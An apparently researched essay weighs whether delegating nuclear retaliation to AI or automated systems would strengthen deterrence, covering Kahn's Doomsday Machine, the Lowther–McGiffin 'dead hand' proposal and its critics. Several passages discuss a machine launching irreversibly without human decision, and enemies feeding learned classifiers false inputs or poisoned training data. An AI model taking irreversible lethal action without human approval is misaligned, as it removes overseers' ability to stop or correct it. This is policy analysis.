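# Would AI control of nuclear retaliation strengthen or weaken deterrence, and how far does the answer depend on cyber-security?

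## How nuclear deterrence works and what an AI could be given to decide

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. In its usual form, deterrence by punishment, a would-be attacker holds back because it expects the harm from retaliation to outweigh anything it could gain. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) counts nine countries that now have nuclear weapons. Some strategists propose giving part or all of the decision to retaliate to an artificial intelligence (AI) system, so that retaliation depends less on leaders living long enough to order it. Whether this would strengthen deterrence depends on what the system would decide and on whether an enemy could switch it off or trick it into firing.

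The threat works only if weapons remain after the attack and somebody can still use them. President John F. Kennedy said in his 1961 budget message that enough American weapons had to "survive a first strike" to "inflict unacceptable loss" on the attacker (reprinted in U.S. Naval Institute, 1964). Strategists call nuclear retaliation after such an attack a second strike.

Three years before Kennedy's message, Wohlstetter (1958) warned in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay for the RAND research institute, that a second strike is much harder to guarantee than it sounds. A journalist had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that even with the bombers scattered across ten sites in very strong shelters, the chance of any one of them surviving the missiles aimed at it would be about one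 in a million. The essay lists six things a retaliatory force must do: operate affordably in peacetime while keeping accidents and false alarms under control, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy its target.

Proposals for automatic retaliation address the decision hurdle. Submarines that an enemy cannot find can survive an attack, but they will not retaliate if they never receive an order. An attacker might therefore try to kill the leaders who could give the order or cut their communications, which is called decapitation.

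A nuclear force that deters attack in normal times may still tempt one side to strike first in a crisis. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work shaped much of this theory, called the balance stable only when neither side, "in striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back". *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) starts from this definition. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) treats stability as a more demanding test than deterrence, and defines it as a condition in which neither side sees the other as having a motive to strike first in a crisis. It measures stability by comparing how badly a side would fare if it struck first with how badly it would fare if it waited and perhaps was hit.

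In a simplified version of the comparison, a leader puts the chance of an imminent enemy attack at *p*, expects a loss of *F* from striking first and *W* from being struck first, and expects no loss if both sides hold back. Striking first looks better whenever *F* < *p* × *W*. If both arsenals would largely survive a first strike, *F* is nearly as large as *W*. With invented values of 90 and 100, the leader would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an attack before striking first made sense. If a first strike could destroy most of the enemy's weapons, or kill the people who would order them fired, *F* might fall to 30, and a suspicion of just over 30 per cent would be enough. Each side also knows that the other can make the same calculation, which raises *p* for both.

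### From detection to launch

A state's nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures used to warn, order and restrain its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American NC3 comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and puts the cost of sustaining and modernising them at $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

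*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs the path from detection to launch using public documents and interviews with former officials. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines almost as soon as it launches. Ground stations send the data to a command centre in the Pentagon, to NORAD (the joint American and Canadian warning command) and to Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. Warning teams judge how confident they are that an attack is coming. If confidence is high, officers open an emergency conference and bring in increasingly senior people, up to the president if necessary. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably call the president at once.

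About ten minutes after launch, radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can begin to pick up long-range missiles in mid-flight. The Pentagon uses both satellites and radars because they rely on different physics, so a glitch that affects one should not affect the other. It calls this "dual phenomenology". But Knight-Boyle points out that a president under this much time pressure might order a launch before the radars have added any evidence.

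Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the emergency conference turns into a formal decision conference. The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. An aide carries a briefcase, the "football", with a book of prepared strike plans. The president picks one, or asks for something else if time allows, and proves his identity with a code card. The Pentagon centre then turns the order into a coded message of about 150 characters, which it could send within a minute. Nobody can reverse the order. Bruce Blair, an expert on American nuclear command cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), estimated that land-based missiles would fire two minutes after the message was sent and submarines after 15.

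All of this has to happen before the incoming missiles arrive. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024) gives a flight time of about 30 minutes for a missile fired from Russian territory and perhaps half that for one fired from a submarine nearer the coast. Some analysts estimate that detection, assessment and transmission would leave the president less than ten minutes to take in the warning, look at the options and choose.

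Leaders would have little time to decide on retaliation because an enemy knows where the missile silos and main command centres are and, on most days, where the president is. Launch on warning means retaliating after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, explains that the United States has kept the ability to fire while under attack so that it can retaliate before it loses most of its weapons, its command system and perhaps its president.

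The alternative is to absorb the attack and answer with whatever survives. The United States would have a lot left, since submarines at sea and bombers already in the air might escape, and specially equipped aircraft can take over from a destroyed command centre. Winnefeld argues that a delayed-response option would make everyone safer. Other critics of prompt launch point to the false warnings of the Cold War and say that a president who could not fire within half an hour would have to wait for better evidence. Defenders of prompt launch answer that nothing compels a president to fire early, that no sensible president would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack, and that an enemy facing both options has more to fear. They are right that a president who can launch early can still choose to wait. But waiting is only useful if someone with authority to fire survives the attack, and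 a country with few submarines or a fragile command system can count on that less than the United States can.

### Always and never

Every nuclear command system must ensure that weapons always fire when a legitimate authority orders it and never fire otherwise. Feaver (2017), a political scientist, told a Senate hearing that this "always/never dilemma" is central to nuclear command and control. Horowitz and colleagues quote Scott Sagan, a historian of nuclear accidents, who calls meeting both demands "impossible".

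The demands conflict on the question of who may give the order, among others. If only one person can, a single warhead that kills that person may prevent retaliation altogether. If twenty officers can, an attacker has almost no chance of killing them all first, but any of them might misread a situation, panic or act on their own. Wohlstetter noted in 1958 that forces which rely on extreme decentralisation of control to survive bring a higher risk of accidents. Arceneaux, in an essay on command systems, argues that states endanger stability when they give lower commanders the ability to fire early in a crisis.

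The same conflict arises in how a system treats evidence, because any change to the rule for combining sensor reports that reduces false alarms also makes the system miss more real attacks. Suppose a satellite and a radar are each wrong one time in a hundred, whether or not an attack is under way, and assume their errors are independent. A rule that requires both to report an attack will raise a false alarm in only one of every 10,000 checks made when there is no attack, but it will miss about one real attack in 50. A rule that accepts a report from either sensor will miss only one real attack in 10,000, but it will raise a false alarm in about one of every 50 checks made when there is no attack.

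Better sensors reduce both kinds of mistake, and better analysis of what the sensors report would too. In the example, halving each device's error rate makes both mistakes rarer under either rule. This is the real attraction of AI in early warning. Feaver cautioned that each fix of this sort may have side effects that people understand only after they have thoroughly exercised the system.

### A ladder of delegation

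"AI control of nuclear weapons" covers several different arrangements. The table orders them by how much they leave to national leaders at the moment of decision. It includes predelegation, which needs no AI, because that is the older, human answer to decapitation.

| Arrangement | What happens in an attack | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI-sorted warning | Software filters and ranks sensor data | Whether the attack is real, and how to respond |
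| AI-recommended option | Software also proposes a response | Whether to accept the proposal |
| Predelegation | Officers use authority that leaders gave them in advance | An officer decides whether the stated circumstances hold |
| Automatic retaliation after detonations | A machine orders the launch when it registers nuclear explosions and has lost contact with leaders | Only whether to switch the system on beforehand |
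| Automatic retaliation on warning | A machine orders the launch when sensors report incoming missiles | Only whether to switch the system on beforehand |

The United States is already working on AI to sort early-warning data. Its early-warning systems have long been partly automated, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators spend less time on false tracks. Similar tools could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. The Pentagon's innovation unit has also announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections analysts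 might miss.

AI may also enter nuclear decision-making less directly. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points to the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking command systems across the armed services. AI is central to the strategy's plans for interpreting incoming information, and one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

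How far any of this has gone is somewhat unclear. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. That is hard to reconcile with the Space Force software, because missile-warning satellites and radars are part of American NC3. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) also mention continuing work on AI for NC3 cyber-security, though they judge that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work.

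An automatic retaliation system, once switched on, orders a launch when set conditions are met, with no further human decision. Its trigger condition is the evidence on which it fires, and the last two rows of the table differ only in this condition. A nuclear explosion on home soil produces light, shock and radiation that several kinds of instrument can detect, whereas a missile warning is an inference that explosions are coming. But if the system waits for explosions, the country has already been hit and has lost any weapons that the first warheads destroyed. A system triggered by a warning could launch missiles before they are destroyed in their silos, but it would fire on the kind of evidence that has misled warning crews before.

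Real systems can also fit more than one row. The Soviet Perimeter system did, if Schwartz and Horowitz are right that a machine handed launch authority to a duty officer after losing contact with the leadership.

### Fixed rules and learned systems

None of these automatic systems strictly needs AI in the modern sense. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish older, rule-based automation from machine learning. In a rule-based system, engineers write the conditions as if-then statements, such as "if the system is on, has registered a detonation and has received nothing from the leadership for a set number of minutes, then send the launch order." Autopilots and nuclear power plants have relied on such automation for decades. Anyone with access to the rules can read them, and the same inputs always produce the same output, but the rules cover only the situations the engineers thought of.

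Engineers build a learned system differently, by showing it many examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit them. The result may be a network that rates an incoming signal as, say, 97 per cent likely to be a missile. It may catch patterns that nobody could have written down as a rule. But Messmer (2025) explains in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that people have difficulty working out how such a network reached its answer, and that there is very little data from real nuclear crises to train it on. Horowitz and colleagues add that an enemy could feed the network false inputs designed to make it misclassify with high confidence, or tamper with its training data. They concluded in 2019 that machine learning was too immature to run nuclear operations without human control.

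The two kinds would probably be combined in one machine. A learned classifier could decide what counts as a missile, and a simple fixed rule could decide how to respond. Even if the rule were clear, an inspector who read only the rule would learn almost nothing about when the machine would fire, because that would also depend on what the classifier counted as a missile.

### Where the disagreement lies

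The main dispute is over the two automatic arrangements. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence analysts, have argued that the United States needs its own "dead hand" to deter an attack on Washington. Schwartz and Horowitz think automation could make some threats more believable, but they advise NATO countries to avoid it. Official American policy is consistent with their advice, since it keeps a human "in the loop" for any decision to use nuclear weapons. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, finds that nearly everyone agrees on that principle.

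A quieter dispute concerns AI that only sorts information or makes recommendations. Messmer thinks faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis, but that a false alarm from a system nobody can explain could be devastating. Shanahan regards a ban on machines authorising a launch as the relatively easy part. He worries more about AI in sensors, intelligence reports and ordinary military networks, where it may give leaders false confidence in what they think they know, sometimes without their realising that AI shaped it. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, increases the danger. A president with eight minutes left might defer to a screen showing 97 per cent, even though the decision is still formally the president's.

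## The theoretical case for automatic retaliation

The argument for letting a machine order the launch starts from a weakness in the threat of retaliation. Before a war, a government has strong reason to threaten a devastating reply, because the threat may prevent an attack. Once warheads have landed, the threat has failed, and carrying it out cannot undo the losses. Surviving leaders might still retaliate out of anger or duty, or to limit further attacks, but they might also hold back in the hope of sparing what is left of their country. It is also possible that no leaders survive. An attacker who expects hesitation or no response has less to fear than the size of the other side's arsenal suggests.

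A machine could help with either difficulty. If it fires after losing contact with the leadership, it can retaliate even when leaders are no longer able to give the order. If nobody can stop it, it will also retaliate when leaders are able to give the order but unwilling to.

### Binding oneself

Thomas Schelling gave the classic answer to the problem of will in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He started with an army that has a bridge behind it. The army may retreat if the enemy keeps advancing, so the enemy keeps advancing. If the army burns the bridge, the enemy has to reckon with defenders who can only fight. Schelling applied the same logic to a threat to blow up the world. If a government could credibly arrange matters so that it had to carry out the threat, whether it wished to or not, he thought the arrangement would not even be crazy, provided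 that the enemy understood the consequences and had control over himself. On this reasoning, the government would never have to carry out the threat.

Politicians of the time sought the same effect. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Some French commentators proposed putting France's nuclear force legally beyond civilian control. Schelling did not want Washington to copy the Soviet performance. He argued that a government that has to appear responsible cannot look impetuous forever, and that one spending 50 billion dollars a year on defence should be able to find a less idiosyncratic approach.

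*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) lists automation among five ways of tying one's own hands that grew out of Schelling's work. The others are brinkmanship, alliance commitments, small "tripwire" garrisons and real or feigned madness. Schelling and his contemporaries were mostly thinking about defending allies. The United States was threatening nuclear war over places like Berlin, and the Soviet Union could reasonably doubt that a president would sacrifice American cities for them. Schelling thought it hardly necessary to tell the Russians that Americans would fight if attacked at home. His argument therefore supports automatic retaliation for an attack on the homeland less than it first seems to. After such an attack, retaliation is more likely to fail because nobody is left to order it than because leaders are unwilling. A government can guard against that by arranging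 for its authority to pass reliably to a machine or an officer.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) also described the threat that leaves something to chance, which nobody has to choose to carry out. In a crisis, both sides put their forces on alert, and an accident, a false alarm or somebody's panic may start a war that neither government decided on. An aggressor who sees that his own moves raise this risk has a reason to stop, even if he is sure that his opponent would never deliberately choose all-out war over the dispute. A small risk may be enough. If a government threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the enemy goes ahead anyway, the government still has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding that war. If it had threatened certain war, it would have to start one or lose its credibility.

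A flawless automatic retaliation system would work like a burned bridge, because the country that built it could not back out of retaliating. A system that occasionally misfired would also leave something to chance. By Schelling's logic, switching it on in a crisis could frighten an enemy into backing down because it might go wrong. Both countries would bear that risk, even when the enemy had done nothing.

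### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

Herman Kahn, another strategist at RAND, imagined an extreme version of the burned bridge. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), an extract from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, describes a device costing perhaps $10 billion whose only function is to destroy all human life. Its builders might bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer that receives signals from hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the device would go off. Barring coding errors, which Kahn called an important technical consideration, this would seem to be the ideal deterrent against a direct attack, because a Soviet leader who ordered one would be killing himself and his whole population.

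Kahn then described a more ambitious version, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine". Its owner would keep the machine's computer well informed about world affairs and publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, with the end of the world as the penalty for any violation. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The two codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a Doomsday Machine. With a milder "Homicide Pact Machine", each side would automatically destroy the other if deterrence failed, but neither would be destroyed by its own equipment.

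Kahn described these machines in order to reject them. According to the Hudson Institute, the research organisation he later founded, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine is frightening, inexorable, and cheap relative to its destructive power. But a single coding error could set it off, and nobody could then stop it. Kahn accepted that it would give deterrence the best possible chance of working, but he thought one still had to ask what would happen if deterrence failed. In that case, the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Giving the trigger back to human leaders would not have satisfied him either, because he doubted that any government would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the entire world.

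Modern proposals would use ordinary arsenals, so they would not kill everyone, but they could still kill too automatically if the machine's evidence were wrong or its owners would have wanted something else on reflection. Their closest precursor is the Homicide Pact Machine, in which Kahn saw many of the same drawbacks in a less extreme form. He considered it dangerous because some people no longer found the idea bizarre.

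He also guessed that most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or give way almost to the point of surrender, than buy a Doomsday Machine. The historical record seems to support him. Reiter (2025), in *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, another chapter of the same book, finds that no state has given a computer the power to launch a war on its own. He explains that governments will give up some credibility to keep the freedom to stay out of the wrong war. Reiter allows that tying one's hands may work, and thinks leaders avoid some of these devices because they would commit them too firmly. Their reluctance is therefore poor evidence that an automatic threat would fail to deter, though it is better evidence that the people who would have to live with the machine consider its drawbacks too great.

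### How much certainty an attacker needs

Whether automatic retaliation is worth its drawbacks depends on how much the extra certainty of retaliation strengthens deterrence. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, addressed such questions by comparing what a government could expect from striking with what it could expect from waiting.

A simple model in the same spirit needs four quantities. The attacker gains *G* if it strikes and no retaliation comes, and loses *L* if retaliation does come. Not striking costs it *S*. The chance of retaliation, as the attacker sees it, is *r*. Striking has an expected value of (1 − *r*) × *G* − *r* × *L*, and waiting has a value of −*S*. With a little rearranging, the attacker prefers to strike only if

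*r* < (*G* + *S*) / (*G* + *L*).

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Let *G* be 10 and *L* be 90. A state that loses nothing by waiting has an *S* of 0, and it will strike only if it puts the chance of retaliation below 0.10. A state that expects to be attacked anyway has a good deal to lose by waiting. If its *S* is 60, it will strike whenever it puts the chance of retaliation below 0.70. (In the earlier comparison of striking first with waiting, *S* was *p* × *W*, so a leader who is 60 per cent sure of an attack that would cost 100 has an *S* of 60.)

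Now suppose that an automatic system raises the chance of retaliation from 0.60 to 0.95.

| Attacker's situation | Value of waiting | Value of striking if *r* = 0.60 | Value of striking if *r* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses nothing by waiting (*S* = 0) | 0 | −50 | −85 |
| Expects to be attacked (*S* = 60) | −60 | −50 | −85 |

Automatic retaliation does not change the calm state's decision, because that state was never going to strike. The frightened state would have struck when the chance of retaliation was 0.60, because it expected to lose 50 by striking and 60 by waiting. At 0.95, striking has the larger expected loss, so the state waits.

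With these values of *G* and *L*, the machine changes the attacker's decision only if *S* lies between 50 and 85. If *S* is lower, a 60 per cent chance of retaliation is already enough to deter. If it is higher, the attacker strikes even at 95 per cent, and once *S* exceeds *L*, no threat of retaliation will deter it, because it expects to lose more by waiting than it could lose to retaliation. The theoretical case for automatic retaliation therefore applies to crises. In ordinary times, a rival that has something to lose and expects no loss from waiting needs very little deterring, and Wohlstetter's question of whether anything would survive to retaliate matters much more than making retaliation slightly more certain.

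The model also holds *S* fixed as *r* rises, although a rival's new automatic launch system might itself make a government more afraid of waiting.

### The Lowther–McGiffin proposal

The best-known modern proposal addresses a lack of time more than a lack of will. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) describe how the time between launch and impact has shrunk. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States, and ballistic missiles cut that to half an hour or less. A RAND engineer they quote thinks hypersonic cruise missiles, which can fly at five times the speed of sound, may leave six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles can fly low and take roundabout routes that radar may not catch, so an enemy could use them to knock out parts of the command system before the main attack. Lowther and McGiffin fear that a president will soon be unable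 to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces in time.

Lowther and McGiffin first consider three remedies that need no AI. The United States could build forces that can survive a surprise attack, for example by putting its land-based missiles on roads and railways. But it would have to accept the deaths of many Americans, possibly including its leaders, and abandon much of a modernisation plan already priced at $494 billion over ten years. Alternatively, it could invest in better intelligence and strike first when an attack looked imminent. They call that "antithetical to American values", though perhaps more acceptable than the destruction of American society. Third, it could place missiles near rivals' borders, so that they face the same time pressure and have a reason to negotiate. But if a single nuclear power such as China refused, a race for first-strike dominance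 would follow. Their fourth option is an AI-based command system. They never formally reject the other three, and say that the choice among them is "not our primary concern", although the paper's title gives a different impression.

The 2019 article is vague about how the system would work. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) provides much of the detail. After the election, in peacetime, the president would review a comprehensive set of possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. Those choices would go into the system, which would have two modes.

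In manual mode, software processes the warning data faster than the present system can. Once the president's emergency conference has begun, the software also shows the response closest to what he chose in peacetime, but he still makes the decision. Lowther and McGiffin think this alone would be an improvement, because a president today would have to decide while trying to get to safety, and would never have practised. Military commanders hold regular nuclear exercises, but according to Lowther and McGiffin the president does not take part.

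In automatic mode, the software detects the incoming weapons, matches the strike to the nearest scenario and itself authorises the response. The president would normally keep the system in manual mode, but could switch it to automatic in a nuclear crisis and warn the enemy that any strike would now bring an automatic response. Lowther and McGiffin hope that this warning would encourage restraint and leave both sides room to back down.

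To guard against error, Lowther and McGiffin require that wherever the system uses AI, several algorithms of different design must all agree on an assessment before the data moves forward. If they disagree, a human has to step in. Lowther and McGiffin compare this to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. They oppose any use of general AI. Their model is a design for autonomous naval vessels in which AI helps interpret sensor data while people plan the top-level decisions in advance.

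Field (2019) points out in *Strangelove redux* that this system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear detonation, so it belongs in the last row of the ladder of delegation. If the worry is only that nobody will be left to give the order, a machine that waits for explosions and lost contact is enough, as long as submarines survive to receive its message. Firing on warning would also launch the land-based missiles before they could be destroyed. In the model, that raises *L*, the damage from retaliation, more than it raises *r*. The extra damage may add little deterrence, because the submarines alone could do damage that few governments would risk.

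Lowther and McGiffin also say that their approach avoids giving AI decision-making authority, but this is only partly true. The president chooses a response to each scenario in advance, but the software determines which scenario is happening. Suppose he has chosen a limited reply to a few missiles heading for remote bases, and an all-out reply to a mass attack on cities. Then forty missiles appear, all heading for command centres near Washington. The software picks the closest match, so the engineers' definition of "closest" determines whether the reply is limited or all-out. A president with even a few minutes to consider the attack might want an option that nobody had thought of.

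Requiring all the algorithms to agree may work less well in practice than in theory. Like requiring both satellite and radar to report an attack, it would reduce false alarms but leave more real attacks unconfirmed. In those cases the system would call for a human when the humans might be dead. Fewer false alarms may justify that risk, but programs that learned from the same data may make the same mistakes, and then their agreement would mean much less. Horowitz, whom Field interviewed, noted that engineers would have to train a warning algorithm entirely on simulated attacks. Lowther and McGiffin reply in effect that the current system collects abundant data for narrow tasks, such as recognising the heat of a missile launch. They are probably right about launches, but recordings of test launches give little indication of what an attack on the United States would look like, and the response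 would depend on matching the attack to a scenario.

### O'Brien's critique and Lowther's answer

Within a month of the original article, Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, argued in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that the strategic picture had not changed much. He went through the new Russian weapons to see which would actually leave a president with less time.

Russia's Avangard is a glide vehicle that is launched on a ballistic missile and then manoeuvres towards its target. On a long flight it is slower than an ordinary long-range missile, so it gives leaders more warning. They might not know where it would land, but they would probably know how many were coming. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, threatens ports and coastal cities but cannot reach inland air bases. It could destroy submarine bases, but some missile submarines are always at sea. O'Brien grants that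 cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could hit Washington with little notice. That threat also existed in the Cold War, and the US government dealt with it partly by spreading its leaders over several fixed and mobile sites. He thinks Russia wants its new weapons to get past American missile defences, as President Vladimir Putin has also said.

O'Brien has the stronger argument about glide vehicles. Lowther and McGiffin stress the vehicles' speed and ability to dodge defences, but neither makes an intercontinental flight shorter than a ballistic missile's. Cruise missiles are a harder case, because both sides agree that the capital is vulnerable to them and differ mainly on whether the country can continue to tolerate that vulnerability. The six-minute figure refers to hypersonic cruise missiles, which Lowther and McGiffin described in 2019 as still in development.

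Even if the time pressure were real, O'Brien thinks there are better ways to relieve it. The government could rely on mobile command posts and duplicate infrastructure. It could restore mid-air refuelling to the next Air Force One, so that a president could stay in the air for hours longer while deciding what to do. It could also send submarines to sea with a sealed "letter of last resort", a form of predelegation. British prime ministers write these letters to tell submarine commanders what to do if the government no longer exists. An enemy cannot know what the letter says, and would be unwise to attack on the assumption that it rules out retaliation.

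In the model, these remedies considerably weaken the case for automation. If they bring the chance of retaliation to 0.90 without automation, an automatic system that raises it to 0.95 changes the attacker's decision only when *S* lies between 80 and 85. When the chance started at 0.60, the range was 50 to 85. Advocates therefore have to show both that the command system is in poor condition and that the cheaper repairs would not work.

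In a related argument, Horowitz told Field that the United States can probably absorb changes in the speed of an attack as long as it has a secure second strike, because it will always be able to retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on a second strike means a first strike has already happened. That is true, and a first strike would be terrible, but the objection does not support their automated system. An enemy who expects a second strike is unlikely to strike first. If the enemy attacks anyway, firing on warning will not stop the warheads already in the air, although it may destroy some held in reserve.

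O'Brien supports using AI in intelligence work. In 1962, American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, months after American leaders had been planning to bomb and invade the island. O'Brien thinks software that connected such evidence quickly would be invaluable in a crisis. But he opposes letting it make the decision, partly because an enemy has a strong incentive to feed it false data.

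Lowther (2019) answered his critics that October in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. He complained that they had misrepresented the article, since AI was one of its four options and he and McGiffin had chosen the title to provoke interest. He insisted that glide vehicles, stealthy cruise missiles, cyber operations and electromagnetic pulses threaten the command system's survival. In his view, both the full peacetime network and the thinner one meant to survive an attack might fail before leaders decided how to respond. He thought competition with Russia and China might eventually change the order of events from "detect, decide, direct" to "decide, detect, direct".

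Lowther's best argument was that critics expect AI to be perfect, although people make mistakes through stress, groupthink and bias. The world has avoided nuclear disaster by putting layers of protection around fallible people, he said, and AI would need the same. He also refused to assume that the limits of AI in 2019 would still hold one, five or ten years later, and events since then have supported him. But he did not answer O'Brien's argument about flight times, or explain why letters of last resort and a refuelled Air Force One would not be enough. His argument about layers also does not fit automatic mode very well. When the algorithms agree, that mode removes the last human layer, and a president who has switched it on has decided to retaliate before anyone has detected anything.

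### Making the enemy believe in the machine

An automatic system deters only if the enemy believes that it exists and is switched on. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet leader installs a Doomsday Machine before telling the world about it, and an attack by a rogue American commander sets it off. Ellsberg recalls, in a passage published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, that Kubrick took the idea of the machine from Kahn. Lowther and McGiffin avoid the Soviet leader's mistake by having the president announce the switch to automatic mode.

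A government without an automatic retaliation system could still announce that it had one, and an enemy who knows this will learn little from the announcement. An enemy can see the smoke when an army burns a bridge, but a switch between manual and automatic mode may leave no trace outside the command centre. The owner could invite foreign inspectors to examine the code, but that would show them how to defeat the system. Exercises or conspicuous new command posts would prove that the owner had spent money, but only a nuclear war would fully prove that the machine could fire without a human.

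Long before anyone proposed using AI to control nuclear retaliation, Schelling wrote that it would be hard to keep the Soviets from expecting Americans to think it over and give them what his children called "one more chance", and that just saying otherwise would not convince them.

Deterrence may not require complete belief in the machine, however. In the model, the frightened state strikes if it puts the chance of retaliation below 0.70. It puts that chance at 0.60 if it is certain there is no machine, and at 0.95 if it is certain there is one. If it is unsure, its estimate falls in between. The estimate passes 0.70 once the state thinks the machine is about 29 per cent likely to exist, so a rumour from a good source might be enough to deter it.

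This helps advocates because it means a real system could deter even a sceptical enemy. But it also weakens their case, because a government might get much of the benefit from a rumour, without building anything that could malfunction. An enemy who has worked this out will trust the rumour less. Survey experiments can measure how much automation adds to the credibility of a threat.

Public threats can also change what a government does, even if they begin as bluff. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy declared that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring "a full retaliatory response". This contradicted his policy of keeping any reply in proportion to the provocation. Schelling still found the statement "not entirely incredible". He thought that senior officials would probably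 have taken it as policy, and that saying it must have made full-scale war after a single explosion somewhat more likely. Similarly, if a president falsely announced that retaliation was automatic, his officers might act as though it were.

### The problem of the override

Any government that built an automatic retaliation system would want a way to override it, because sensors can mistakenly report an attack. But an override restores some of the discretion the system was meant to remove. An enemy who believes that leaders could cancel the launch may also believe that he could persuade or frighten them into doing so.

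Some governments have written orders to guard against this. Schelling cites a Norwegian directive of 1949 that required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government told them to, and to assume that any order to stop issued in the government's name was false. In April 1940 the Swiss army told every soldier that Switzerland would fight if attacked, and that any indication to the contrary was enemy propaganda. Both orders deliberately removed the government's power to call off the fighting. They concerned resistance to an invasion, where soldiers who fight on by mistake can still stop later, but nobody can recall a nuclear missile after launch.

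How much an override weakens deterrence depends on how often the enemy expects leaders to use it after a real attack. In the model, if a machine retaliates with probability 0.95, leaders can cancel just over a quarter of its launches before the frightened state decides to strike. If the enemy expects them to cancel one time in ten, deterrence holds comfortably. If it expects them to cancel half the time, the chance of retaliation falls to about 0.48, below the 0.60 the government had without the machine. That could happen if officers had come to rely on the automatic system and let the older procedures decay.

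It also matters who holds the override. If only the president can cancel automatic retaliation, killing him guarantees it, so an enemy has a strong reason to keep him alive and in contact. This protection against decapitation is perhaps the best argument for combining automation with a veto. But the veto also invites another kind of attack, in which the enemy could destroy the missile silos, leave Washington untouched, and threaten to strike cities unless the president cancels the launch. The president would then face the choice that automation was supposed to remove.

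The switch between manual and automatic mode raises the same difficulty before any attack. A president who can turn automatic mode on can also turn it off, and an enemy may make that its first demand in a crisis. If the president locks the system on for a week, the threat becomes firmer, but he gives up the remedy for a false alarm during that week. Reiter argues that when governments do tie their hands, they do so as loosely as they can while still making the threat credible, which suggests that most would take the same approach to locking the system.

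A time limit on cancellation would partly solve this problem. The owner could allow cancellation until the first nuclear explosion on its soil and forbid it afterwards. A false warning would then do no harm if somebody caught it in time, and a real attacker could not count on the owner changing its mind. This would suit a machine that waits for detonations, because it launches nothing while people are still checking the evidence. It would do little for the system that Lowther and McGiffin propose, which has to fire before the warheads arrive. They propose it because they think a president would have too little time to decide whether to retaliate, but the president would have no more time than that to cancel a launch.

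## How automatic retaliation could make war more likely even if it worked as designed

Some of the critics' arguments against automatic retaliation would hold even if the sensors never made a mistake, no enemy could hack the system, and it did exactly what its owner had told it to do. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two ways states can end up in a bigger war. In accidental escalation, a state does something its leaders never intended, because equipment fails, somebody blunders or the leaders lose control of their forces. In inadvertent escalation, the leaders do what they intended without knowing that it crosses the other side's red line. Perfect equipment would prevent many accidents, but an enemy could still misjudge where the red line was.

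Much depends on the trigger condition, because a system that waits for detonations avoids some of the dangers of one that fires on warning.

### Conditions fixed in advance

The owner of an automatic system has to decide beforehand what counts as an attack. An enemy who knew that it took five nuclear explosions to trigger Kahn's Doomsday Machine could have set off four. Lowering the number to one would prevent this, but then any nuclear explosion would trigger the machine, whoever caused it.

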